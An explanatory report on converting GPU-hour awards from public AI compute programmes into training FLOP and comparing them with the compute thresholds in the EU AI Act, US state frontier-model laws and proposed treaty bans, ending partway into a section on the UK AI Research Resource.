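# Compute awards from public AI programmes compared with frontier training thresholds

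## How GPU-hours are converted into training FLOP

Governments in several countries provide time on public supercomputers to researchers and companies that work on artificial intelligence. Four of the better-known programmes are the UK's AI Research Resource, the AI Factories of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), and Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI). All four award hours of processor time. Legislators and treaty drafters instead identify the most powerful AI models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, and their best-known thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Comparing an award with these thresholds requires knowing which chip it covers, how well the training run uses that chip, and what the programme counted as an hour.

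A processor trains a model by adding and multiplying numbers, and each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while a processor's speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The two are easy to confuse because speed is often written "FLOPS" and a total "FLOPs". For example, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the NAIRR pilot's machines had a capacity of 3.77 exaFLOPS (a speed of 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s) and that the pilot had allocated 3.2 yottaFLOPs (a total of 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP).

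A GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip, for one hour. Ten GPUs running for ten hours use 100 GPU-hours, as do 100 GPUs running for one hour. Some programmes instead count node-hours, where a node is one server in a supercomputer and commonly holds four or eight GPUs.

No training run keeps its chips at peak speed, because GPUs have to wait for data from memory, for results from other GPUs and for restarts after a fault. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves overall.

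### The standard conversion

Take one NVIDIA H100, the chip that most comparisons use as a yardstick. Its peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 bits of memory. Developers have trained most large language models in that format. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so at full speed the chip would perform 989 × 10^12 × 3,600, or 3.56 × 10^18 FLOP. At a utilisation of 40% it performs 1.42 × 10^18. Multiplying by the number of GPU-hours gives the training compute that an award can buy:

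training FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × 0.40

From here on, "the standard conversion" means this formula, with the peak speed of whichever chip the award is for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help developers work out whether the EU's AI Act applies to a model, give the same formula without fixing utilisation at 40%. They write it as C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of GPUs, L is the time in seconds, H is peak speed and U is utilisation. N · L is the number of GPU-hours converted to GPU-seconds.

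The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation, while the standard conversion assumes 40%. For a model that took 370,000 H100 hours, the Commission's figure is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP and the standard conversion gives 5.3 × 10^23. Actual utilisation varies, but a measurement on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, gives some support for 40%. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that replaces the arithmetic of a training job with a pause as long as the chip would need at its theoretical limit. A real PyTorch training job on one LUMI node took about 2.5 times as long, or 40% of the limit. This result covers only one server and one kind of model, and jobs that span hundreds of servers usually lose more time to communication.

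The conversion also assumes the whole award goes into one training run. Projects spend some of their hours on trial runs, failed experiments and tests of the finished model, and the Commission lets developers leave out most of this work when they count training FLOP. The result is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of the training FLOP a developer would count.

### Peak speeds of the chips

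Choosing the wrong peak speed can easily put the conversion off by a factor of two. NVIDIA lists the server version of the H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, but this speed assumes sparsity. Without sparsity, the chip runs half as fast, according to a datasheet with rounded figures (NVIDIA, 2024). To use sparsity, the developer sets two of every four neighbouring weights in a model to zero, and the chip skips them. *LEONARDO* (Turisini, Amati and Cestari, 2023), a description of the EuroHPC supercomputer in Bologna, presents this as a gain at inference time, when a finished model is answering queries. Ordinary training is dense, with no such zeros to skip, so 989 TFLOP/s is the figure to use.

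The H200 and the GH200 use the same generation of processor as the H100, with more memory but the same arithmetic peak. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) supports this for the H200. It reports 6.22 exaFLOP/s in half precision (16-bit) for the Japanese machine's 6,128 H200s, or 1,015 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is slightly above the dense figure and far below the sparse one. Below, "H100-class" refers to all three chips. A slower H100 on a plug-in card also exists, with a dense peak of about 756 TFLOP/s.

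Sources differ on the speed of Leonardo's GPUs, which are custom A100s with more of the chip enabled. Turisini and colleagues give 358 TFLOP/s per GPU, 15% more than the standard A100's 312. Raffi and colleagues give 4,313 PFLOP/s (thousand trillion FLOP/s) for all 13,824 GPUs, or 312 TFLOP/s each, so they evidently used the standard specification. The table lists both figures, and the conversions for Leonardo awards use the custom one.

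LUMI's chip, the AMD MI250X, has two dies in one package. *How LLM models are trained on LUMI* (Kallio, 2024) gives 192 TFLOP/s per die, or about 383 for the package. Intel quotes about 830 TFLOP/s for the Max 1550, the chip in the UK's Dawn machine. Raffi and colleagues put a rack of 72 newer NVIDIA GB300 GPUs at 360 PFLOP/s, or 5,000 TFLOP/s per GPU. This is almost certainly the sparse figure again, so the table halves it.

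| Chip | Example of a machine | Dense 16-bit peak, TFLOP/s | FLOP per GPU-hour at 40% | Relative to an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, standard | Delta (US) | 312 | 4.5 × 10^17 | 0.32 |
| A100, custom | Leonardo (EuroHPC) | 358 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 0.36 |
| MI250X, both dies | LUMI (EuroHPC) | 383 | 5.5 × 10^17 | 0.39 |
| Max 1550 | Dawn (UK) | about 830 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 0.84 |
| H100 | MareNostrum 5 (EuroHPC) | 989 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1 |
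| H200 | ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 989 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1 |
| GH200 | Isambard-AI (UK), JUPITER (EuroHPC) | 989 | 1.4 × 10^18 | 1 |
| GB300 | newest NVIDIA generation | about 2,500 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 2.5 |

A GPU-hour on Leonardo provides a little over a third as many FLOP as one on JUPITER, so two awards with the same number of GPU-hours can differ in training FLOP by a factor of nearly three, even when both are converted correctly.

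Reversing the conversion gives the GPU-hours that a training run of a given size would need. The last column shows how long 1,024 H100-class GPUs would take to complete the run if they were used for nothing else.

| Training compute | H100-class GPU-hours | GPU-hours on Leonardo | Time on 1,024 H100-class GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7,000 | 19,000 | 7 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 190,000 | 3 days |
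| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | 1.9 million | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 19 million | 9 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 190 million | 8 years |

### Counting from the model: 6 × parameters × tokens

A second method ignores the hardware and counts the arithmetic from the model's design. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, another 4 FLOP. Hence

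training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The Commission recommends the rule for large dense models, in which every parameter handles every token. In a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, each token passes through only a small part of the network, so the parameter count must include only the parameters active for a given token. Using the full count would inflate the FLOP estimate several times over.

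Prelude 9B is a useful example because its developers have published nearly everything about it. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium that builds open language models, announced it on 2 December 2026. OpenEuroLLM's announcement, *Prelude 9B*, describes a dense model trained on about 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. With 9 billion parameters, the rule gives 6 × 9 × 10^9 × 10^13 = 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The exact parameter count, which OpenEuroLLM puts at 9,094,607,872, raises this to 5.46 × 10^23. The 10 trillion tokens include a final phase of about 2 trillion, during which the developers gradually reduced the size of the adjustments to the model's parameters.

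The simple rule is a good approximation because two corrections to it roughly cancel. The rule counts about 1.07 billion Prelude parameters that form a lookup table, which turns each incoming token into a list of numbers without any multiplication. Leaving them out lowers the total by 12%. The rule also omits the work of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the others in the same passage. By the per-layer formula that Raffi and colleagues use, attention adds roughly 7% to 15% at Prelude's passage length of 4,096 tokens, depending on whether the software skips the comparisons with later tokens, which the model does not need. With both corrections, the total is between 5.2 and 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

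The rule would not hold for all of OpenEuroLLM's training of Prelude. The consortium later extended the model's context, the length of text it can take in at once, from 4,096 to about 256,000 tokens. The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the passage length, so on passages that fill the longer window, attention would take roughly five to ten times as much compute as everything the rule counts. The consortium's announcement does not give the number of tokens used in this stage. Such stages are usually short, so the effect on the total is probably small, but a developer who applied the rule to long-context training would report far too low a figure.

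Combining the two methods gives a rough estimate of how long Prelude took to train. One GPU-hour on Leonardo is 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP by the standard conversion, so Prelude's 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP needs about 1.06 million GPU-hours, which is 1,034 hours, or 43 days, on 1,024 GPUs. With the standard A100's peak speed, the estimate would be 1.21 million GPU-hours and 49 days. OpenEuroLLM has published the run's throughput logs but gives no total run time in its announcement or on the model's page, so 43 days remains an estimate. It covers only computing time and excludes waiting in the machine's queue and pauses between stages. A million GPU-hours is about a tenth of what OpenEuroLLM (2025) holds across four EuroHPC machines, including Leonardo. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 18 times as much compute as Prelude.

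OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025) reports both GPU-hours and tokens for a smaller project by the same consortium, so it can be used to test the 40% utilisation figure. Each model has 2.15 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, which takes 1.29 × 10^21 FLOP. The compute budget was about 3,000 GPU-hours on LUMI. This must be the budget for each model, because training all 38 in that time would have required the chips to run at about twelve times their peak speed. At the peak of 383 TFLOP/s per GPU, 3,000 hours would produce 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so utilisation was about 31%. Small models tend to use chips less efficiently than large ones, but the result suggests that 40% is, if anything, slightly high for a public machine.

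The methods do not always agree this well. The model with 370,000 H100 hours, one of the small models the European Commission uses as illustrations, is a language model with 1 billion parameters. If it took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the second method implies that it was trained on 108 trillion tokens, but no other language model in the Commission's list exceeds 36 trillion. Utilisation may have been far below the assumed 50%, or many of the hours may have gone into work other than training that one model. In either case, multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed utilisation can overstate the compute used to train the final model several times over.

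### How far errors in the inputs move the result

Plausible utilisation ranges from about 25% to 50%. Prelude would have taken 69 days at the low end and 34 at the high end. For an award of fixed size, utilisation changes the total FLOP instead. An H100-class GPU-hour yields 0.9 × 10^18 FLOP at 25% and 1.8 × 10^18 at 50%, so reaching 10^25 FLOP takes 11.2 million hours at 25% and 5.6 million at 50%. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. An estimate that assumes 40% utilisation is within that margin if the true value is 50%, but not if it is 25%.

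For models trained with 8-bit arithmetic, the higher 8-bit speed can be the right figure to use. An H100 runs twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, at 1,979 TFLOP/s dense, and the Commission tells developers to count every operation equally whatever its precision. An hour of 8-bit training can therefore count for up to twice as many FLOP towards a legal threshold. The gain is smaller in practice because developers keep the most sensitive parts of the calculation in a more precise format and the faster chips spend more of their time waiting for data. The A100 and the MI250X have no 8-bit floating-point mode, so the issue does not affect awards on Leonardo and LUMI. It also does not affect estimates made with the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, because training the same model on the same text takes the same number of operations in either format, though fewer hours in 8-bit.

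Treating a sparse peak speed as dense also doubles the result, and in this case the doubling is an error. The mistake appears in careful technical work. *Accelerating radio astronomy imaging with RICK* (2026) gives Leonardo an AI performance of about 10 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but 13,824 GPUs at a dense speed of 358 TFLOP/s make 4.95 exaFLOP/s. Press releases tend to give a headline speed for the whole machine, which can be checked by dividing it by the number of GPUs and comparing the answer with the chip table. CSET used dense speeds for NAIRR but assumed full utilisation, so its 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP falls to about 1.3 × 10^24 at 40% utilisation.

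Confusing node-hours with GPU-hours is a worse mistake. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* records an award of 600,000 node-hours on Leonardo for a project to train a model of 27 billion parameters. Leonardo has four GPUs per node, so the award is 2.4 million GPU-hours, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Reading the figure as GPU-hours would give 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is a quarter of the correct total and below 10^24. Another project on Leonardo, OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt*, has an award of 3,000,000 GPU-hours. This is a quarter larger than the first award, but it would look five times as large to a reader who ignored the units.

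Each MI250X on LUMI contains two dies, so the software on a node shows eight GPUs where there are four packages, as Kallio explains, and "GPU-hour" may refer to a die or a package. At four packages per node, an award of 800,000 node-hours would give 3.2 million GPU-hours and 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting eight GPUs per node and giving each the speed of a full package would raise the estimate to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistaking the node-hours for GPU-hours would lower it to 4.4 × 10^23, about an eighth of that higher estimate.

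On ABCI, the factor of eight arises because each node holds eight H200s. Takano and colleagues report that users can book a whole node or a one-GPU slice of it, so both node-hours and single-GPU hours are in use. An allocation of 100,000 node-hours corresponds to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for 100,000 single-GPU hours.

An error in the FLOP estimate is more likely to put an award on the wrong side of a threshold when the estimate is close to that threshold. An award estimated at 2 × 10^23 FLOP stays in the same power of ten even if the true figure is four times as high, but one estimated at 9 × 10^23 moves to the next if the true figure is more than about 11% higher. If awards were spread evenly over the orders of magnitude, the share placed in the wrong power of ten would be the base-10 logarithm of the error factor.

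| Error | Factor | Share of awards that land in the wrong power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Standard A100 speed for Leonardo's custom chip | 1.15 | 6% |
| 40% assumed, 50% achieved | 1.25 | 10% |
| 40% assumed, 25% achieved | 1.6 | 20% |
| 8-bit training counted as 16-bit | up to 2 | up to 30% |
| Sparse speed taken for dense | 2 | 30% |
| One die taken for a whole MI250X, or the reverse | 2 | 30% |
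| Node-hours read as GPU-hours, four GPUs per node | 4 | 60% |
| Node-hours read as GPU-hours, eight GPUs per node | 8 | 90% |

For public awards, the unit on the award notice matters far more than utilisation, although utilisation gets most of the attention in discussions of training compute. Errors can also compound. If someone reads node-hours as GPU-hours on a machine with eight GPUs per node, and the project trains in 8-bit at 50% utilisation, the true figure could be up to 20 times the estimate. An estimate of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, based on a supposed 100,000 H100-class GPU-hours, would then rise to 2.8 × 10^24, which is still less than a third of 10^25.

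## The training thresholds in law and treaty proposals

A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP for the European market, or more than 10^26 in California, must meet testing, documentation or reporting requirements, but does not need a regulator's approval to begin training. Several treaty proposals would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. One of them sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which the 600,000 node-hour award on Leonardo exceeds.

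### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure directly, the act uses training compute as a proxy. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, the act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

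The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can contest the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the amount of compute used to train it. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

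*Recital 112* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that a provider should notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. It gives the reason that developers plan training well ahead and allocate the compute upfront. A public award is a written allocation of a stated amount of compute, so a project that received enough hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and planned to use them on one model, could hardly argue that it learned the size of the run only at the end.

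A much lower figure helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The act does not give one, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft guidelines had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final versions. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model above the 10^23 threshold is not general-purpose if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, while one below it may be if it is versatile enough.

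Some publicly funded projects cross this lower threshold. Prelude 9B's training compute, about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, is more than five times the threshold, while each of OpenEuroLLM's 38 smaller models falls short of it by a factor of nearly 80. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a provider releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights public, the act waives the first two duties but still requires the copyright policy and the summary. The waiver does not apply to models with systemic risk.

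The act partly exempts research. It does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, or to research and testing before a model reaches the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A university group that trains a model, studies it and writes a paper therefore has no duties as a provider, however much compute it used.

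The exemption is less certain once the group releases the model. Releasing a model for free can still count as placing it on the market if this happens in the course of a commercial activity, and it is unclear when a university or a publicly funded consortium is acting commercially. If a start-up uses a public award to build a product, its model clearly falls under the act on release. The act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the supercomputer is located. A company that trains on a British or Japanese public machine and sells in France has the same duties as one that trains on Leonardo.

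### The 10^26 line in the United States

The 10^26 threshold entered US policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including their safety test results and the measures protecting their weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because the drafters worried that a much smaller specialised model could help someone design a pathogen. The order also required owners of computing clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 FLOP/s to report them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Of its two training thresholds, an ordinary public award could have reached only the biological one, which takes about 70,000 H100-class GPU-hours.

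California kept the higher threshold of 10^26 operations. The act it passed in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model, one trained on broad data for general use, that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same definition. New York repealed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and replaced it with a new one, in a bill published by the New York State Senate. The Illinois definition is in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

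All three acts divide developers by income. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short transparency report when releasing the model, covering details such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that injures someone, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The acts define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

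The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The acts share these requirements but differ in several other ways.

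| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement for large developers | none | every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | every year, plus a fee |
| Independent audit of large developers | none | none | every year from 2028 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | disclosure from 2027, risk framework from 2028 |

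The New York date comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the codified version of the law. The disclosure statements are the closest these acts come to a prohibition. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement only covers who owns the company and whom to contact, and the requirement does not vary with the model's size above the threshold.

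New York's penalties also depend on revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with modest revenue that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations would still have to report incidents and publish a transparency report. It would not face those fines if it failed to do so.

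The revenue test protects start-ups better than it protects universities. A large research university can take in more than $500 million a year, and if it trained a frontier model, a literal reading of the California act could place it among the large developers. New York's act explicitly exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they carry out academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, the consortium that runs a shared AI supercomputer for New York's research institutions. California's act has no such exemption, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York and Illinois also define a "person" as an individual, a company or another non-governmental organisation, which probably excludes a government agency that trains a model on its own machine.

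These exemptions matter little in practice so far. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take around 80 times the compute of the 600,000 node-hour Leonardo award. California evidently did not expect the holders of public compute to become frontier developers, since SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI. The legislature noted in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

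### Treaty drafts that prohibit training

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long argued that superhuman AI could lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full treaty text with a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would supervise training and computer chips. No state has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

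The draft sets three limits on training:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs approval before it starts and must accept monitoring.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is prohibited. This includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is prohibited, apart from special exceptions.

To get approval, the developer would hand over its training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and give the technical body's staff supervised access to all of the training data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and each would have to agree in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training or order a pause. Training below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, but that is only about 7,000 H100-class GPU-hours, so foreign inspectors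 would have to approve individual research projects on a public supercomputer.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they propose limiting training compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose 10^24 because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and because it leaves a margin for better algorithms. Some existing models already exceed this limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, which they put at 3 × 10^24. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below current practice.

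The lower limit for post-training addresses models trained before the ban takes effect. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and the weights of many were freely available. A treaty could not stop people from running them, but it could stop anyone from improving them substantially. Models at the 10^22 FLOP threshold have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to reach it by accident. Monitoring all training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would also show the technical body whether algorithms were improving despite the treaty's restrictions on research.

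Because of that last concern, they consider a cap on compute alone insufficient. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, a permitted training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general AI. It also lets the technical body's director change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the change can last up to 30 days without the leading states' approval.

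The draft would also require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which is more than almost any individual spends on computers. A footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab. Smaller clusters would be very hard to find, and Scher and colleagues expect even the 16-H100 limit to be difficult to enforce.

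The 16-H100 threshold for declaring a cluster is meant to fit the training limits. The proposal's calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, at which 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. With the slower 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation of the standard conversion, the same runs would take 18 days and five years. An undeclared cluster is therefore a poor way to break the 10^24 ban. The fit is looser for post-training. On the first, more optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would reach the prohibited 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days, so someone with half a million dollars could break that rule without owning a cluster large enough to declare.

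All public supercomputers would fall under these rules, since the draft gives "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. ABCI 3.0, with 6,128 H200s, exceeds the threshold by a factor of nearly 400. The draft still permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling, as long as it does not advance general AI abilities. The technical body could also authorise exceptions for activities such as medical technology, which could exceed 10^24 under its oversight.

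The monitoring would still affect scientific computing. Facilities would declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors might rerun some jobs to check the declarations. The draft lets the technical body apply lighter methods to clusters that are less likely to be used for AI. The body could also limit the numerical precision of chips to keep AI work separate from other work. A limit on 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic might barely affect traditional physics simulations, which usually need 64-bit numbers, but it would immediately affect a lab that trains neural networks to predict the weather. Many public supercomputers combine AI chips and ordinary processors in the same facility. The draft calls on states to avoid this, although its commentary says the separation is not strictly necessary.

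Other proposals are simpler. The main provision of *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023) is a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposed caps of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for the speed at which a system runs. His training cap is a thousand times MIRI's, largely because the two are meant to stop different things. Aguirre's would have left the models of early 2025 legal and blocked much larger successors, while MIRI's would forbid developers to repeat training runs that several companies have already completed. No public award comes near 10^27 FLOP, so of the two caps, only MIRI's would affect public computing programmes.

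### Frontier runs and the dispute over 10^25

The largest training runs have already passed all the legal thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimated in 2025 that xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. That is 50 times the EU's threshold and five times the American states'. The newest frontier models probably used even more compute, but their developers rarely publish the figures. The table shows where three models would fall under each set of rules if someone trained them from scratch.

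| Threshold, FLOP | Source | Effect of crossing it | Prelude 9B, 5.5 × 10^23 | DeepSeek-V3, 3 × 10^24 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft | approval and monitoring | over | over | over |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | probably a general-purpose model | over | over | over |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft | prohibited | under | over | over |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | presumed systemic risk | under | under | over |
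| 10^26 | California, New York, Illinois | transparency and reporting duties | under | under | over |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's proposal | prohibited | under | under | under |

The number of models above each threshold has grown quickly. About 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, according to an estimate that MIRI cites. Epoch AI counted at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that may be above it, according to The Stack's news report on the Commission's guidelines, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. These counts are more than a year old, so the current totals must be higher. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028.

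This growth is the main reason to think the 10^25 threshold is out of date. It was meant to cover models comparable to the most advanced ones, and it was close to the frontier when only GPT-4 and a few others had crossed it. A model that barely crosses it today has about a fiftieth of Grok 4's training compute. If the law is supposed to follow the frontier, the threshold has to rise. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would capture a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

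Better algorithms are a reason to lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold rather than raise it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model of 10^25 FLOP with about 4 × 10^23. That trend is an average, and many projects will fall short of it. But models with GPT-4's abilities can now be trained well below the threshold, so if those abilities justified extra scrutiny in 2023, raising the threshold would exempt more models that warrant it. Whether 10^25 is too low or too high therefore depends on whether the law is meant to cover the most capable models of the day or all models above a fixed level of danger.

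The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities refers to the most advanced models, which suggests that the compute threshold should rise with them. Recital 111 describes the number as an initial threshold, to be adjusted for algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it, while cheaper hardware is usually a reason to raise it because it makes large runs more common.

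Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to reduce risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accepted that compute is a crude measure but defended it as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can check it. They argued that crossing a threshold should lead to closer examination but should not by itself determine what safety measures a developer must take. The EU's presumption, which a provider can contest, fits this role better than MIRI's ban does. The filter is becoming somewhat less accurate as developers gain more ability from the compute a model uses while answering, which a count of training FLOP leaves out.

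The European Commission had not changed the threshold as of 27 July 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus reform package amended other parts of the AI Act, but the Commission's edition of the text marks no amendment to Article 51. The article requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do this through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. In California, the Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

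Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would change very little for public computing programmes, because their typical awards are already far below 10^25. Lowering it to 10^24 would matter more. The award for the 27-billion-parameter project on Leonardo converts to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so if the project spent nearly all its hours on one general-purpose model and released it on the EU market, that model could be presumed to pose a systemic risk.

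## The UK AI Research Resource: awards from 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies free time on publicly funded supercomputers. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding agency, runs most of its access routes. Awards range from 10,000 GPU-hours, for newcomers testing their code, to 1.4 million, the most that one project could request in summer 2026. These awards equal 1.4 × 10^22 to 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard conversion. The largest exceeds the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training, but is a fifth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold.

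AIRR began with two machines. According to the government's overview, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448 GH200s and Dawn at the University of Cambridge has 1,024 Intel Max 1550s. Isambard-AI's peak dense 16-bit speed is about six times Dawn's. A third machine, Zenith, opened to its first users at Cambridge in August 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* describes servers with eight AMD MI355X GPUs each but does not give the number of servers. According to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026), the £36 million investment was meant to raise the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold.

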